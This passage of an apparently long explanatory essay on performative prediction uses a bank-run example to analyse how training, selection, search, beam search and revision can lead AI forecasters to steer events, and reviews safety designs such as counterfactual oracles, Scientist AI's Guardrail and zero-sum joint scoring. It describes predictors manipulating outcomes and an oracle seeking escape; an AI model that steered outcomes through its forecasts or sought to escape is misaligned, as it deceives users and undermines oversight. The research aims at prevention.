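This equals the average of S(p, y) ∇ln π(p) over the announcements the newspaper prints and the outcomes that follow. A developer can therefore estimate it from realised scores alone, without a formula for f, because each score already reflects the announcement's effect on the depositors.

Suppose the predictor in the bank run sometimes announces 89 per cent and sometimes 91. If the chance of a run were 90 per cent in either case, both announcements would have an expected score of 0.8198 and training would favour neither. But announcing 91 produces a run 90.6 per cent of the time and has an expected score of 0.8300, while announcing 89 produces one 89.3 per cent of the time and has an expected score of 0.8096. The difference in score, divided by the 0.02 between the two forecasts, is 1.02, which matches the steering term in the table. Training will therefore push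 the predictor above 90 per cent, even though 90 per cent was already accurate.

When the predictor tries only similar announcements, the difference in average reward is small compared with the random variation in outcomes. The newspaper would need about 4,400 trials of each announcement before the average difference was twice its standard error. A predictor that tried 80 and 100 per cent would need about 50 of each. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts always rewards steering, but how quickly a predictor learns to steer depends on how much its announcements vary and how often it forecasts. A traffic service could provide thousands of trials in a year, but a town's bank could not.

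Oesterheld and colleagues note that Q-learning, which estimates the average score of each possible announcement and picks the one with the highest, also ends at the performatively optimal report. In the bank run example, it would find 100 per cent from any starting point if it tried every announcement often enough. The step-by-step method above can get stuck at 3 per cent if it begins with announcements close to 50.

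Reinforcement learning stops rewarding influence on the outcome if the procedure separates the forecast that affects the event from the forecast that is rewarded. Oesterheld and colleagues point to decoupled approval, which draws the two independently. The newspaper would draw two forecasts from the same predictor, print the first and score the second. Depositors never see the second forecast, so raising it can increase the reward only by making it more accurate.

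Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models, could have nearly the same effect by accident. It draws several answers to one question and rewards each according to how far it beats the group's average. Suppose a newspaper printed one of eight answers and scored all eight on the same outcome. If the printed answer made a run more likely, it would raise the scores of the other answers that gave a run a high probability almost as much as its own, and subtracting the average would remove nearly all of the gain. The steering term would return in full if the newspaper printed each answer in a different town and scored it on what happened there.

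### Selection among trained predictors

A stop-gradient in the training step doesn't remove the reward for influencing the outcome if somebody later chooses between predictors by their live scores. Krueger and colleagues drew attention to this in 2020 using population-based training, which trains many copies of a system in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest with altered versions of the strongest. In simple simulations, they found that adding such an outer loop could produce systems that changed their own future inputs to perform better, even though the inner training had given them little reason to.

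In the bank run, suppose copies of the predictor operate in separate towns with identical depositors. Each learns an internal estimate by live training with no steering term. They differ only in a multiplier that stretches the printed forecast away from 50 per cent. A copy with a multiplier of 1 settles at 10 or 90 per cent and scores 0.820. A copy with a multiplier of 1.25 settles either at an internal estimate of 94.6 per cent, printing 100 and scoring 0.892, or at 8.1 per cent, printing zero and scoring 0.838. Both scores are higher than 0.820, so the outer search keeps the copy with the larger multiplier, even though no step of the inner training rewarded exaggeration.

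Krueger and colleagues had treated influence on the outcome as a hidden incentive, but later researchers made it an explicit objective. In 2021, Izzo and colleagues showed how to estimate the whole gradient of S(p, f(p)) in order to find performatively optimal models, and others found methods that work without gradients. This is reasonable for a firm whose loss function measures something it wants to reduce, but it builds distortion into forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues warned again in 2023 that a search over learning algorithms that keeps those with the highest accumulated score will favour algorithms that optimise their influence directly. A company does the same thing on a small scale whenever it tests several forecasting models on the public and keeps the one with the best record.

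### How language models learn to forecast

By 2025, developers were training language models to forecast with reinforcement learning, the method that keeps the steering term. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes using the negative Brier score directly as the reward, and reports that Turtel and colleagues improved Brier scores by 5 to 10 per cent this way.

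The term is usually zero because of the questions used in training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an open model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with a reward based on the Brier score. The model searched the web, read pages and consulted financial data before giving a probability. Every question had already resolved, and filters restricted the model to information published before each question's cutoff. Its answers came after the events and couldn't affect them, so f′(p) was zero throughout. Training improved calibration by 30 to 40 per cent.

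Reinforcement learning on resolved questions, like supervised learning on a fixed record, does not determine the predictor's objective. The model learns to give whatever answers score well, and on these questions honest answers score the same as answers meant to influence the outcome.

Extreme forecasts can arise without steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* warns that models trained on outcomes for long enough may drift towards 0 and 100 per cent, which it considers a likely sign that they have stopped searching and reasoning properly. It suggests stopping the training early. An output-conditioned predictor also announces 100 per cent in the bank run example, but a model trained on questions that were already resolved cannot have learned to do so by moving events. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter would have to compare the model's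 forecasts on questions its answers can affect with its forecasts on similar questions they cannot.

Training on open questions removes the guarantee that f is flat. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) describes FutureWorld, in which a model gathers evidence about events that have not yet happened and receives its reward after they resolve. One advantage is that the model can't have memorised the answers, as it may have done for resolved questions that appeared in its pretraining data. Because the forecast now comes before the outcome, it could influence the outcome, but only if it has some way to affect events. A forecast of an election changes no votes if nobody outside the training system acts on it and the model can only read websites, not write to them. The steering term would appear once developers trained a deployed forecaster on the same answers that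 its customers had used.

Some developers reward a model for agreeing with a market's price instead of the outcome, which Xu et al. explain reduces variance but adds bias. A price is less erratic than a single yes or no, but it may be wrong. The price may also be easier for a forecast to influence than the outcome is. If traders in a small market copied the model's forecasts, the price would follow them, and the model could earn a perfect reward for any number without learning anything about the event.

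## How the way answers are generated matters

Developers can keep the steering term out of training, but a trained model still needs a procedure that turns its predictions into an answer. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a predictor can come to steer events even though training passed no gradient through its influence on them. The first is search, in which the model, or a program built around it, compares possible predictions and picks one by its expected score.

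Suppose the newspaper's model has learned only from old bank records. Training rewarded only accurate estimates, but the model has learned the reaction function f from past announcements and the withdrawals that followed. The table shows what the newspaper would print if it used this model with each of four procedures.

| Procedure | Printed forecast | Chance of a run once printed |
|---|---|---|
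| Single pass, expecting to print 50% | 47.6% | 44.6% |
| Search for the best expected quadratic score | 100% | 94.6% |
| Beam search over stories, expecting a reassuring forecast | "No run" | 8.1% |
| Revision of the single-pass answer until it stops changing | 10% | 10% |

### One pass or many candidates

In a single pass, the program gives the model the question and the data, the model computes once, and the program prints the result. The weak point is the model's expectation of what the newspaper will print, which makes the forecast three points off in this example. A single pass can also contain a hidden search if the model has learned to compare answers internally.

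One example of an explicit search is the short program mentioned earlier, which tries every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and keeps the one with the best expected score. For each percentage, the model estimates the chance of a run given that the newspaper has printed that figure. None of the 101 estimates is skewed to raise the score, but the program still predicts that a run is certain. The model wasn't trained on the output-conditioned objective, S(p, f(p)), which is introduced by the line of code that picks the best candidate.

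The same thing happens if the newspaper wants a yes or no and the program picks the answer most likely to be right. It predicts a run, because that forecast is slightly more likely to come true than a forecast of no run.

A narrower search has less influence on the outcome. For example, a program might draw eight drafts from the model and keep the one with the best expected score. If the drafts ranged from 40 to 55 per cent, it would print 40, which scores 0.538, compared with 0.504 for the single-pass answer.

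The search also depends on whether the model treats the newspaper printing 90 as a cause of what follows or as evidence about the bank's condition. If alarming forecasts in the old records appeared mostly when banks were already weak, the model may attribute the effects of that weakness to the forecasts. The program would then choose answers partly based on the bank conditions they used to indicate.

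### Stories that contain the forecast

Language models write text piece by piece. A program can draw each piece at random, using the model's probabilities, or it can look for the most probable text as a whole. Beam search is an approximate way to find the most probable text. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, extends each in several ways, discards all but the most probable, and repeats. Later words can therefore determine which earlier words are kept.

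In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, Byrnes described how this could lead to manipulation. In one example, operators ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then feed it journal articles about whatever it names. The system considers several accounts of how the text will continue and picks the most coherent one. If articles about pyrite are confusing and articles about hematite are clear, it may answer "hematite" because the text that follows will be easier to predict.

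A reader objected that confusing articles are no evidence against "pyrite". The model should predict that some article about pyrite will follow that answer, even if it can't predict which one. Suppose it gives pyrite a 60 per cent chance and hematite 40 per cent, and the most likely opening of an article has a chance of 1 in 1,000 after "pyrite" and 1 in 100 after "hematite". The most likely combination of answer and opening then has a probability of 0.0006 for pyrite and 0.004 for hematite. Beam search looks for the most probable sequence, so it is likely to return "hematite". Sampling one token at a time gives "pyrite" 60 per cent of the time, as it should.

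Byrnes accepted that a consistent set of probabilities, sampled in this way, would avoid the problem. He still expected practical systems to judge a few specific stories by rules of thumb and sometimes make this mistake. The reader also pointed out that training by gradient descent discourages an improbable opening, even one that would make the rest of the text easy to predict. This is a good argument about training, but it doesn't apply to a program that later searches for the most probable whole text.

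When a generated story includes a forecast, beam search can favour forecasts that come true. Maxwell gave an example in the discussion of his follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*. A system generates a million unfinished stories in which an important person consults a predictor, each with a different reply. The search discards stories in which the reply turns out to be false, because they are improbable, and keeps those in which the prophecy fulfilled itself.

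A small version of the bank run shows how this works. The program expects the newspaper to print "no run" with a probability of 80 per cent and "run" with a probability of 20, which readers take as forecasts of 0 and 100 per cent. There are four possible stories:

| The newspaper prints | What happens | Probability of the story |
|---|---|---|
| "No run" | No run | 73.5% |
| "Run" | Run | 18.9% |
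| "No run" | Run | 6.5% |
| "Run" | No run | 1.1% |

A search that keeps two stories discards both failed forecasts. It then returns the most probable story, and the newspaper prints the forecast "no run".

This differs from a search over candidate answers because the story's probability also includes the chance that the newspaper would print that forecast. If the program gave the two forecasts equal probability, the story with the run would be the more probable, at 47.3 per cent against 46.0. Whether the run happens therefore depends on how likely the program rated each forecast before anyone asked for one. When forecasts defeat themselves, beam search no longer favours successful ones. In the pandemic example, every story with a successful forecast has a probability of zero, so beam search can only select a story in which the forecast fails.

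### Revision until the answer stops changing

A program can also revise a draft until its parts agree. Maxwell used this procedure to argue that a predictor can find self-fulfilling answers without a self-model. It only needs to believe that some predictor, not necessarily itself, is always right.

Suppose a program is forecasting a bank run, and it believes that the newspaper relies on an infallible forecaster. It proceeds as follows:

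1. It guesses that the forecaster will announce 30 per cent.
2. It works out how depositors would react, and finds that a run would have a 24.6 per cent chance.
3. Since the forecaster is never wrong, the program changes the imagined announcement to 24.6 per cent.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the announcement and the chance of a run agree, at 10 per cent.

The program never compares 10 per cent with 90 per cent to see which would score better. If nobody reads its answer, 10 per cent is a guess about what the forecaster will announce, and it is wrong if the forecaster announces 90. If the newspaper prints the answer, or the forecaster copies it, the answer comes true. The forecaster doesn't have to be infallible, or even exist yet, as long as the program predicts there will be one.

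Revision works like repeated retraining, the loop that the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses to describe performative prediction. But in revision the depositors are imaginary, and only the last answer reaches the newspaper. Users can also run the loop unintentionally. In another of Maxwell's examples, operators puzzled by a changing answer keep asking the same question until the predictor, which takes each previous answer into account, repeats itself.

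As with retraining, the starting draft determines which self-consistent answer the program finds. The pandemic example of Boeken and colleagues has no self-consistent answer, so the program never finishes, and stopping it at any point gives a wrong answer.

Rounding can also make the program stop too early. If it works in whole percentages, a draft of 58 per cent gives a 57.5 per cent chance of a run, which it rounds back to 58. The program gets stuck like this at every whole number from 58 to 62. Without rounding, repeated revision would move the forecast out of that range unless it started at exactly 60.

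Maxwell came to doubt that this process would always reach a self-consistent answer. In reply to a reader, he described a program that makes small changes to a story and keeps those that make it more plausible. If the infallible forecaster's announcement doesn't match the outcome, changing the announcement removes that conflict but may create another, because depositors would react differently to the new announcement. Such changes may not make the story as a whole more plausible, so the program can get stuck. He still thought a self-consistent story would be among the most plausible, and that a good search would tend to find one.

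A false belief about a predictor can become true because the predictor holds it. A reader of Maxwell's earlier post imagined a system that believes the metal box on its owner's desk always issues whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The system has no interest in paperclips and doesn't know that it is the box. The owner asks whether his digital records will survive for a century, and the answer affects how carefully he protects them. The system reasons that a low probability would make him buy more paper, and therefore more paperclips, so the box will announce the lowest self-consistent probability. Because that probability is self-consistent, it is also a correct answer, so the system gives it and behaves exactly as it believed the box would.

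### Mistaking a guess for evidence

A language model also conditions on its own output in another sense, because it generates each word based on the ones it has already written. It may treat those words as evidence about the world. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the resulting errors self-delusions.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records don't include what the expert knew. As a predictor, the model works perfectly. It gives each box an even chance at first, and once it sees the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

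Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. It then reads "box 1" in its own record, where that choice has always meant that the prize was in box 1, and becomes certain of winning. It would have been equally certain if it had picked box 2. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which is no evidence about where the prize was beforehand:

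P(prize | box 1) = 1

P(prize | do(box 1)) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Ortega and colleagues also tried a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that imitates the expert initially gives each machine a 20 per cent chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own play as the expert's, its probability that machine 3 is the best rises to 33 per cent, because the expert's apparent choice is stronger evidence than the loss. If it treats the play as an intervention, the probability falls to 8 per cent.

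In the three sample games printed for each method, the model that treated its own plays as evidence settled on the wrong machine twice. In one of those games, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. The model that treated its plays as interventions found the best machine in all three. Three games are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic, since every losing play made the same machine look better to the first model.

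Self-delusion distorts the model's estimate without moving the prize or changing which machine is best, whereas steering changes the event itself. The evidential predictor made a similar inference when it took its own high answer as a sign of a hidden network fault, but it used that inference to choose its answer. The sequence model makes the inference after it has chosen.

The two problems can combine when somebody publishes the forecast. Suppose a language model is trained on reports by analysts who had inspected banks' books, but not on the books themselves. The analysts called 30 per cent of banks unsound. Runs followed at 90 per cent of those banks and at 5 per cent of the rest. When asked for a report on a new bank, the model writes "unsound" 30 per cent of the time. When it does, it treats the word as an analyst's finding and forecasts a 90 per cent chance of a run. If it treated the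 word as an intervention, it would forecast 30.5 per cent whichever word it had written. But if the newspaper prints the 90 per cent forecast and depositors react as before, the forecast is exactly right. The random choice of word has then probably ruined the bank, and the mistake would not show up in the forecasting record.

### Teaching a model to discount its guesses

Ortega and colleagues propose preventing self-delusion by training the model on situations that its own choices create. The model predicts what the expert would do and samples its action from that prediction. An expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what they would have done, and training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. The model also learns to predict what happens after its own action. In the box game, it learns to expect a prize only half the time, because that is how often it finds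 one. A stop-gradient on the sampled action prevents gradients from flowing back through it during training.

This method, which they call counterfactual teaching, requires an expert who can comment during training, because old records are not enough. If the model opens a different box from the one in the record, the record can't show how a game with that hidden state would have continued. Adding more records doesn't help, because another game that starts with the model's choice may have a different hidden state. They left training from records alone as an open problem. They also expect little self-delusion where the model can observe nearly everything the expert knew.

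In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert during the corrective training. They trained a small network to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed. The expert players in the training data knew the whole code, so the lock always opened once they had set the last switches. When the network played, it guessed those settings and then predicted that the lock would open.

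The researchers trained the network further on its own games, marking each failed attempt as a failure. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the network's expectation of success and the true chance, fell from 1.39 to 0.18 as the network learned how often its guesses failed. Its success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because it still had no way to determine the code.

They found a related problem in how a model predicts its own future choices. In a game of three rounds, a player picks a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round gives an even chance whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose a model is trained on players who choose at random, and developers ask it to play like a winner. Random players who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winners started with a heart. The model therefore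 usually starts with a heart, because it predicts its own later moves as if they would be random too. If it started with a diamond, it would go on to win every time.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if developers repeatedly retrain the model on its own winning games. For a published forecast, however, selecting successes can reintroduce steering. Suppose the newspaper's model initially prints "run" and "no run" equally often, and developers retrain it only on the forecasts that came true. Since "run" comes true slightly more often, its share rises to 50.7 per cent after one round and passes 90 per cent after 76. Training on every forecast together with its outcome, as in the padlock experiment, would teach the model about its errors without favouring self-fulfilling forecasts.

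### Models that reason at length

Language models can also repeat their own mistakes when no fact is hidden from them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model looked up a word and added its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate after long histories without errors, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

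The dictionary contained everything the task required, whereas in the problem of the two boxes the expert knew something the model didn't. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models were producing the most likely continuation of the text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more. The mistakes may have served as evidence about what kind of writer was producing the answers.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every previous answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may have weakened the history's influence. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their answers did not fully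 solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that the difficulty of each step matters, since a counter that only had to increase by one stayed accurate where the running total failed.

A forecaster that works out each answer from scratch may therefore be less influenced by its previous forecast. But it still reads its own words while it reasons. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how much those words matter by having a model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the forced moves followed the inserted text.

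The reasoning also made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs, which Okcu and colleagues estimated from its internal activity. The value the model lost by choosing moves that didn't suit those beliefs fell from 0.467 to 0.268 on their scale. But the estimated beliefs did not become more precise. On grid positions that weren't used to train their measuring tool, they could identify the model's exact location 34.8 per cent of the time before it reasoned and only 13.1 per cent of the time afterwards. A forecaster's reasoning could likewise change how it selects an answer without improving its estimate of the event.

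The grid experiment's method could also be used to study published forecasts, although the experiment itself involved moves. An experimenter could give a model the bank-run curve, interrupt its reasoning at intervals and ask what the newspaper should print. If the forecasts approached 90 per cent and stayed there, the model would probably be revising towards a self-consistent answer. If they continued to 100 per cent while the model still put the chance of a run at 94.6 per cent, it would be choosing its answer to improve its score.

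## Designs that remove the influence or the choice

A stop-gradient keeps the steering term out of training, but a later search or selection step can bring it back. Some researchers have therefore looked for designs in which a predictor either can't benefit from its influence or can't choose how to use it.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a predictor that can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer. Each question goes through the same steps:

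1. The predictor gives its answer, and a random device decides whether to hide it.
2. On the rare occasions when the device hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. No person ever sees it.
3. On all other occasions the predictor scores zero and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

Let ε be the chance that the device hides the answer, and q₀ the chance of the event when nobody reads it. The predictor's expected score for answering p is then

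ε × S(p, q₀)

Its answer can't change q₀, so under a strictly proper rule it does best by reporting q₀, however small ε is. In the bank run, where a run has a 30 per cent chance if the newspaper prints nothing, a counterfactual predictor of this kind answers 30 per cent. (Decoupled approval, which prints one forecast and scores another, leads to a different answer, because depositors have still reacted to the printed forecast.)

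Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the predictor is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping, and that at least one possible answer would get its operators to release it. Giving that answer doesn't raise its score, because it receives a score only when nobody reads the answer. The argument depends on an automatic scorer that the predictor can't tamper with, and on questions resolving properly even when the predictor's answers stay hidden. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment even if the doctors never see the answer.

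To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of its original figure plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would have earned 6, the right hidden forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5.

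### What the hidden answers cost, and how they leak

Hudson and Treutlein describe how developers could train such a predictor by running it on live questions, hiding a small random share of its answers until the questions resolve, and updating it only on those. Developers can't use old records instead, because these contain no questions on which the predictor's answer would normally have mattered. But the procedure is slow and yields few training examples. If the developers hide one answer in a hundred, ten thousand questions give them a hundred examples, and each example leaves somebody without an answer.

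That person will probably ask again. Suppose the newspaper's editor rephrases the question about the bank and prints the reply. If the reply is 30 per cent, the chance of a run becomes 24.6 per cent, and the automatic system scores the hidden answer against an event with that chance. Training moves the predictor's answer towards 24.6 per cent, and further rounds lower it to 10 per cent through the same steps as the nested simulations. The predictor ends at a self-consistent answer even though developers updated it only on hidden answers.

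The same problem can arise with two counterfactual predictors, even if each is asked only once. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask one about semiconductor prices. Each predictor answers as though nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other's. If two newspapers in the bank-run town use such predictors, one reports p₁ = f(p₂) and the other reports p₂ = f(p₁). Both equations hold only if the two forecasts are equal and self-consistent, at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Hiding one forecast has little effect when depositors can read a nearly identical one in the other newspaper.

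Armstrong and O'Rourke foresaw part of this problem and warned operators not to put a hidden question to a second predictor. The two newspapers could apply the same idea by using a single coin toss to decide whether to withhold both forecasts. Both predictors would then learn to report 30 per cent. But rival companies, along with many other forecasters, would have to agree to withhold their forecasts at the same time.

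Developers could also ask what would happen if the predictor did not exist. Hudson and Treutlein point out that people in such a world would want a predictor and would build one, which brings back the regress. Asking about a world where nobody can build predictors avoids this, but developers can't make questions resolve in such a world, so they can't train on them. The forecasts would also be less useful because the imagined world would be so unlike ours. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) hides the forecast only inside the model that the predictor uses for planning, so every real question can still be answered. The answer then depends on how well that model represents what people do without a forecast.

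The design also controls only how predictions are scored, and the trained predictor may optimize for something else. Hudson and Treutlein compare such a predictor to a person asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight. She knows the fight is fictional, but she may still choose her answer to impress her friends.

### An answer about another world

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if the asker never learned the answer. The asker is about to learn it, so the premise is false from the moment she asks. If events depend on what she comes to believe, the answer describes a world she is not in. Heitzig directs this objection at proposals from the Scientist AI programme to ask only counterfactual questions, including a 2026 report by Fornasiere and colleagues for the research organisation LawZero.

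The objection is sound for depositors, who read 30 per cent but face a risk of 24.6 per cent. It has less force when the forecast is used to decide whether to act. In the pandemic example, a counterfactual predictor reports that an outbreak is certain, policymakers impose social distancing, and no outbreak occurs. The report is false as a forecast, but it gives the policymakers the information they need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point about warnings in general, since people hope a warning will prevent the event it describes. A newspaper could avoid much of the confusion by printing "30 per cent if nobody reacts to this forecast".

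Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a simpler restriction, under which the predictor can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. This limits what a manipulative predictor could write, but it gives little protection in the bank run, where the single word "run" is enough to frighten depositors. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against using this restriction for questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

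### Treating the answer as an intervention

A designer can also leave the influence in place but stop it from affecting what the predictor learns. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. The design separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, the surrounding code that controls what gets published.

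Developers would first rewrite their sources so that the Predictor can distinguish facts from claims. For example, they would replace a newspaper's sentence "The bank is unsound" with a record that the newspaper made that claim on a certain date. They would then train the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follows from a chosen prior and a fixed collection of data.

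The published answer is a separate variable in the Predictor's model of the world, and the Scaffold sets it by intervention. The Scaffold can query the Predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper prints 10 per cent, then repeat the query for 50 or 90. The Predictor's answers are values of the reaction function f. Each query has a single correct answer because it specifies the printed number, so the Predictor doesn't have to find a self-consistent answer or choose between several. Developers could help it learn f by staging small experiments in which a published forecast affects its own outcome.

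Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards a Predictor for what happens after somebody publishes its answers. The ban covers choosing between trained versions as well as gradient updates, so a newspaper that kept whichever version had the best live record would violate it. If a run occurs, developers may still record it as an ordinary fact in a larger data set for the next Predictor.

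The choice among self-consistent answers falls to the Scaffold. It looks for a number p that the Predictor would still endorse after the newspaper printed it:

p = Q(run | do(print p))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. In the bank run, 10, 60 and 90 per cent all pass. The Scaffold picks one using auditable criteria that people wrote in advance, such as a preference for less predicted harm, which would select 10. When no answer passes, it publishes one that comes close to passing. In the pandemic example, printing 50 per cent makes an outbreak certain and gives an error of 50 points, while printing 51 per cent prevents the outbreak and gives an error of 51 points. A Scaffold that gives any weight to harm should print 51.

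A further check, the Guardrail, uses the Predictor to compare the risk of a specified harm with and without publishing the answer. The Scaffold withholds the answer if publishing raises the odds of that harm too much. If the chance of a run is 30 per cent when the newspaper prints nothing, printing a forecast of 90 per cent multiplies the odds of a run by 21, while printing 10 per cent divides them by almost 4.

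This brings back the problem of deciding which outcomes are good, which Hudson and Treutlein had hoped to avoid by using a predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that people must specify what counts as harm, and that finding a definition that withstands determined optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They respond that the definition affects only the Guardrail, where people can inspect it, and is never used to train the Predictor.

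### What Bengio and colleagues prove

Some relabellings of possible futures leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under any such relabelling, the posterior assigns the same probability to a future and its relabelled counterpart, so it can't make one more likely than the other when they are equivalent under the prior.

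They illustrate this with a number z that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor announces a chance of an upward move between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the actual chance. Every announcement in that range is therefore self-consistent, so a predictor could steer z to 10 with exactly correct forecasts by announcing 75 per cent whenever z is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above.

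A predictor with the symmetry can't steer to 10. Swapping up with down requires its tilt at −5 to be the opposite of its tilt at 5, while a predictor steering to 10 tilts upward at both. But the symmetry allows steering to zero, because that means tilting downward at 5 and upward at −5. The protection therefore covers only outcomes that have a mirror image elsewhere. A run and a quiet week at the bank are unlikely to be mirror images, so I don't expect the symmetry to protect depositors much.

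Their main theorem concerns Predictors that training has not yet brought all the way to the posterior. They group possible Predictors by how far they fall short on the training objective, and call a Predictor dangerous if publishing its answers behind the Guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit. At every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a million is dangerous in every group and training makes such Predictors at most a hundred times more common, the chance of getting one is at most 1 in 10,000.

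The inequality is a theorem, but Bengio and colleagues have only informal arguments that C and R are small. They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false answers that support one another, and few randomly initialised Predictors would produce such a pattern. They argue that C is small because no training signal points towards it. Neither quantity has been measured. They have also specified what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they have not yet built it.

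The first of these arguments restricts the theorem to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, which excludes the newspaper's problem because one printed forecast can ruin a bank. The theorem also measures danger by the Predictor's ideal posterior, which may be wrong about depositors. And it covers only one Predictor at a time, so it doesn't address what happens when several read each other's answers, which is how counterfactual predictors leak.

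### Paying two predictors to compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* starts from cases in which a forecast affects events only through somebody's decision. In its main example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance is 90 per cent without the care and 20 per cent with it. Any prediction above 70 per cent lowers the chance to 20, and any other leaves it at 90, so no prediction is self-consistent. Under the quadratic rule, an output-conditioned predictor predicts exactly 70 per cent, so the patients get no extra care and nine in ten die.

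The hospital can instead ask for two predictions, one with the care and one without. Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant, because the forecast has no further effect on the outcome once the action is given. In the pandemic example, the correct predictions are a 0% chance of an outbreak with distancing and a 100% chance without it. Both remain correct after policymakers read them and act on them.

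But a predictor can still get a better score by giving a false forecast about an action that nobody then takes. If it falsely forecasts that more than 90 per cent of patients will die with extra care, the hospital withholds the care and scores only the accurate forecast that 90 per cent will die without it. The predictor's expected squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 if both forecasts had been accurate and the hospital had provided the care.

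The remedy in *Joint Scoring Rules* is to ask two predictors and pay each one its own score minus the other's. Both predictors face the same event, so its unpredictability cancels, and the first predictor's expected payment is

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

where p₁ and p₂ are their predictions for the action taken and q is the true chance. Making the patient's fate easier to predict no longer helps either of them.

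The hospital also needs a rule for handling disagreement. The simplest is to believe the more hopeful prediction for each action, then take the action that looks best. Suppose both predictors claim that 95 per cent of patients die with care. The hospital withholds care, and each predictor is paid zero. Either could earn more by reporting the true 20 per cent. The hospital would believe that report and provide care, and the honest predictor would earn 0.75², or about 0.56, at the other's expense.

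Exaggerating in the other direction fails too. If both predictors claim that only 10 per cent die without care, the hospital again withholds it. One predictor can then switch to the true figure of 90 per cent while the hospital still acts on the other's 10 per cent. The predictor that switches earns 0.8², or 0.64.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proves the general result for two or more predictors. In every equilibrium, where no predictor can gain by changing its report alone, the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. The paper also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to get the protection by accident. Copies that coordinated by timeless reasoning could not both gain either, because their scores always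 add up to zero.

The result assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities, so neither can exploit information that the other lacks. It also guarantees honesty only about the action taken. Both predictors could say that 80 per cent of patients die without care, even if that is false, because the hospital provides the care anyway and nobody tests the claim. If the hospital needs the true figure, it can choose at random among the actions it considers acceptable, and it never has to take a disastrous one.

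A long list of actions is less of an obstacle, because the decision-maker can split the list in half, ask which half leads to the better outcome, and repeat. A thousand actions take about ten comparisons. The actions must be described in detail, however. If the hospital asks only about "extra care" and doctors choose the specific treatment after reading the forecasts, the forecasts can influence the treatment.

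### The toy experiments

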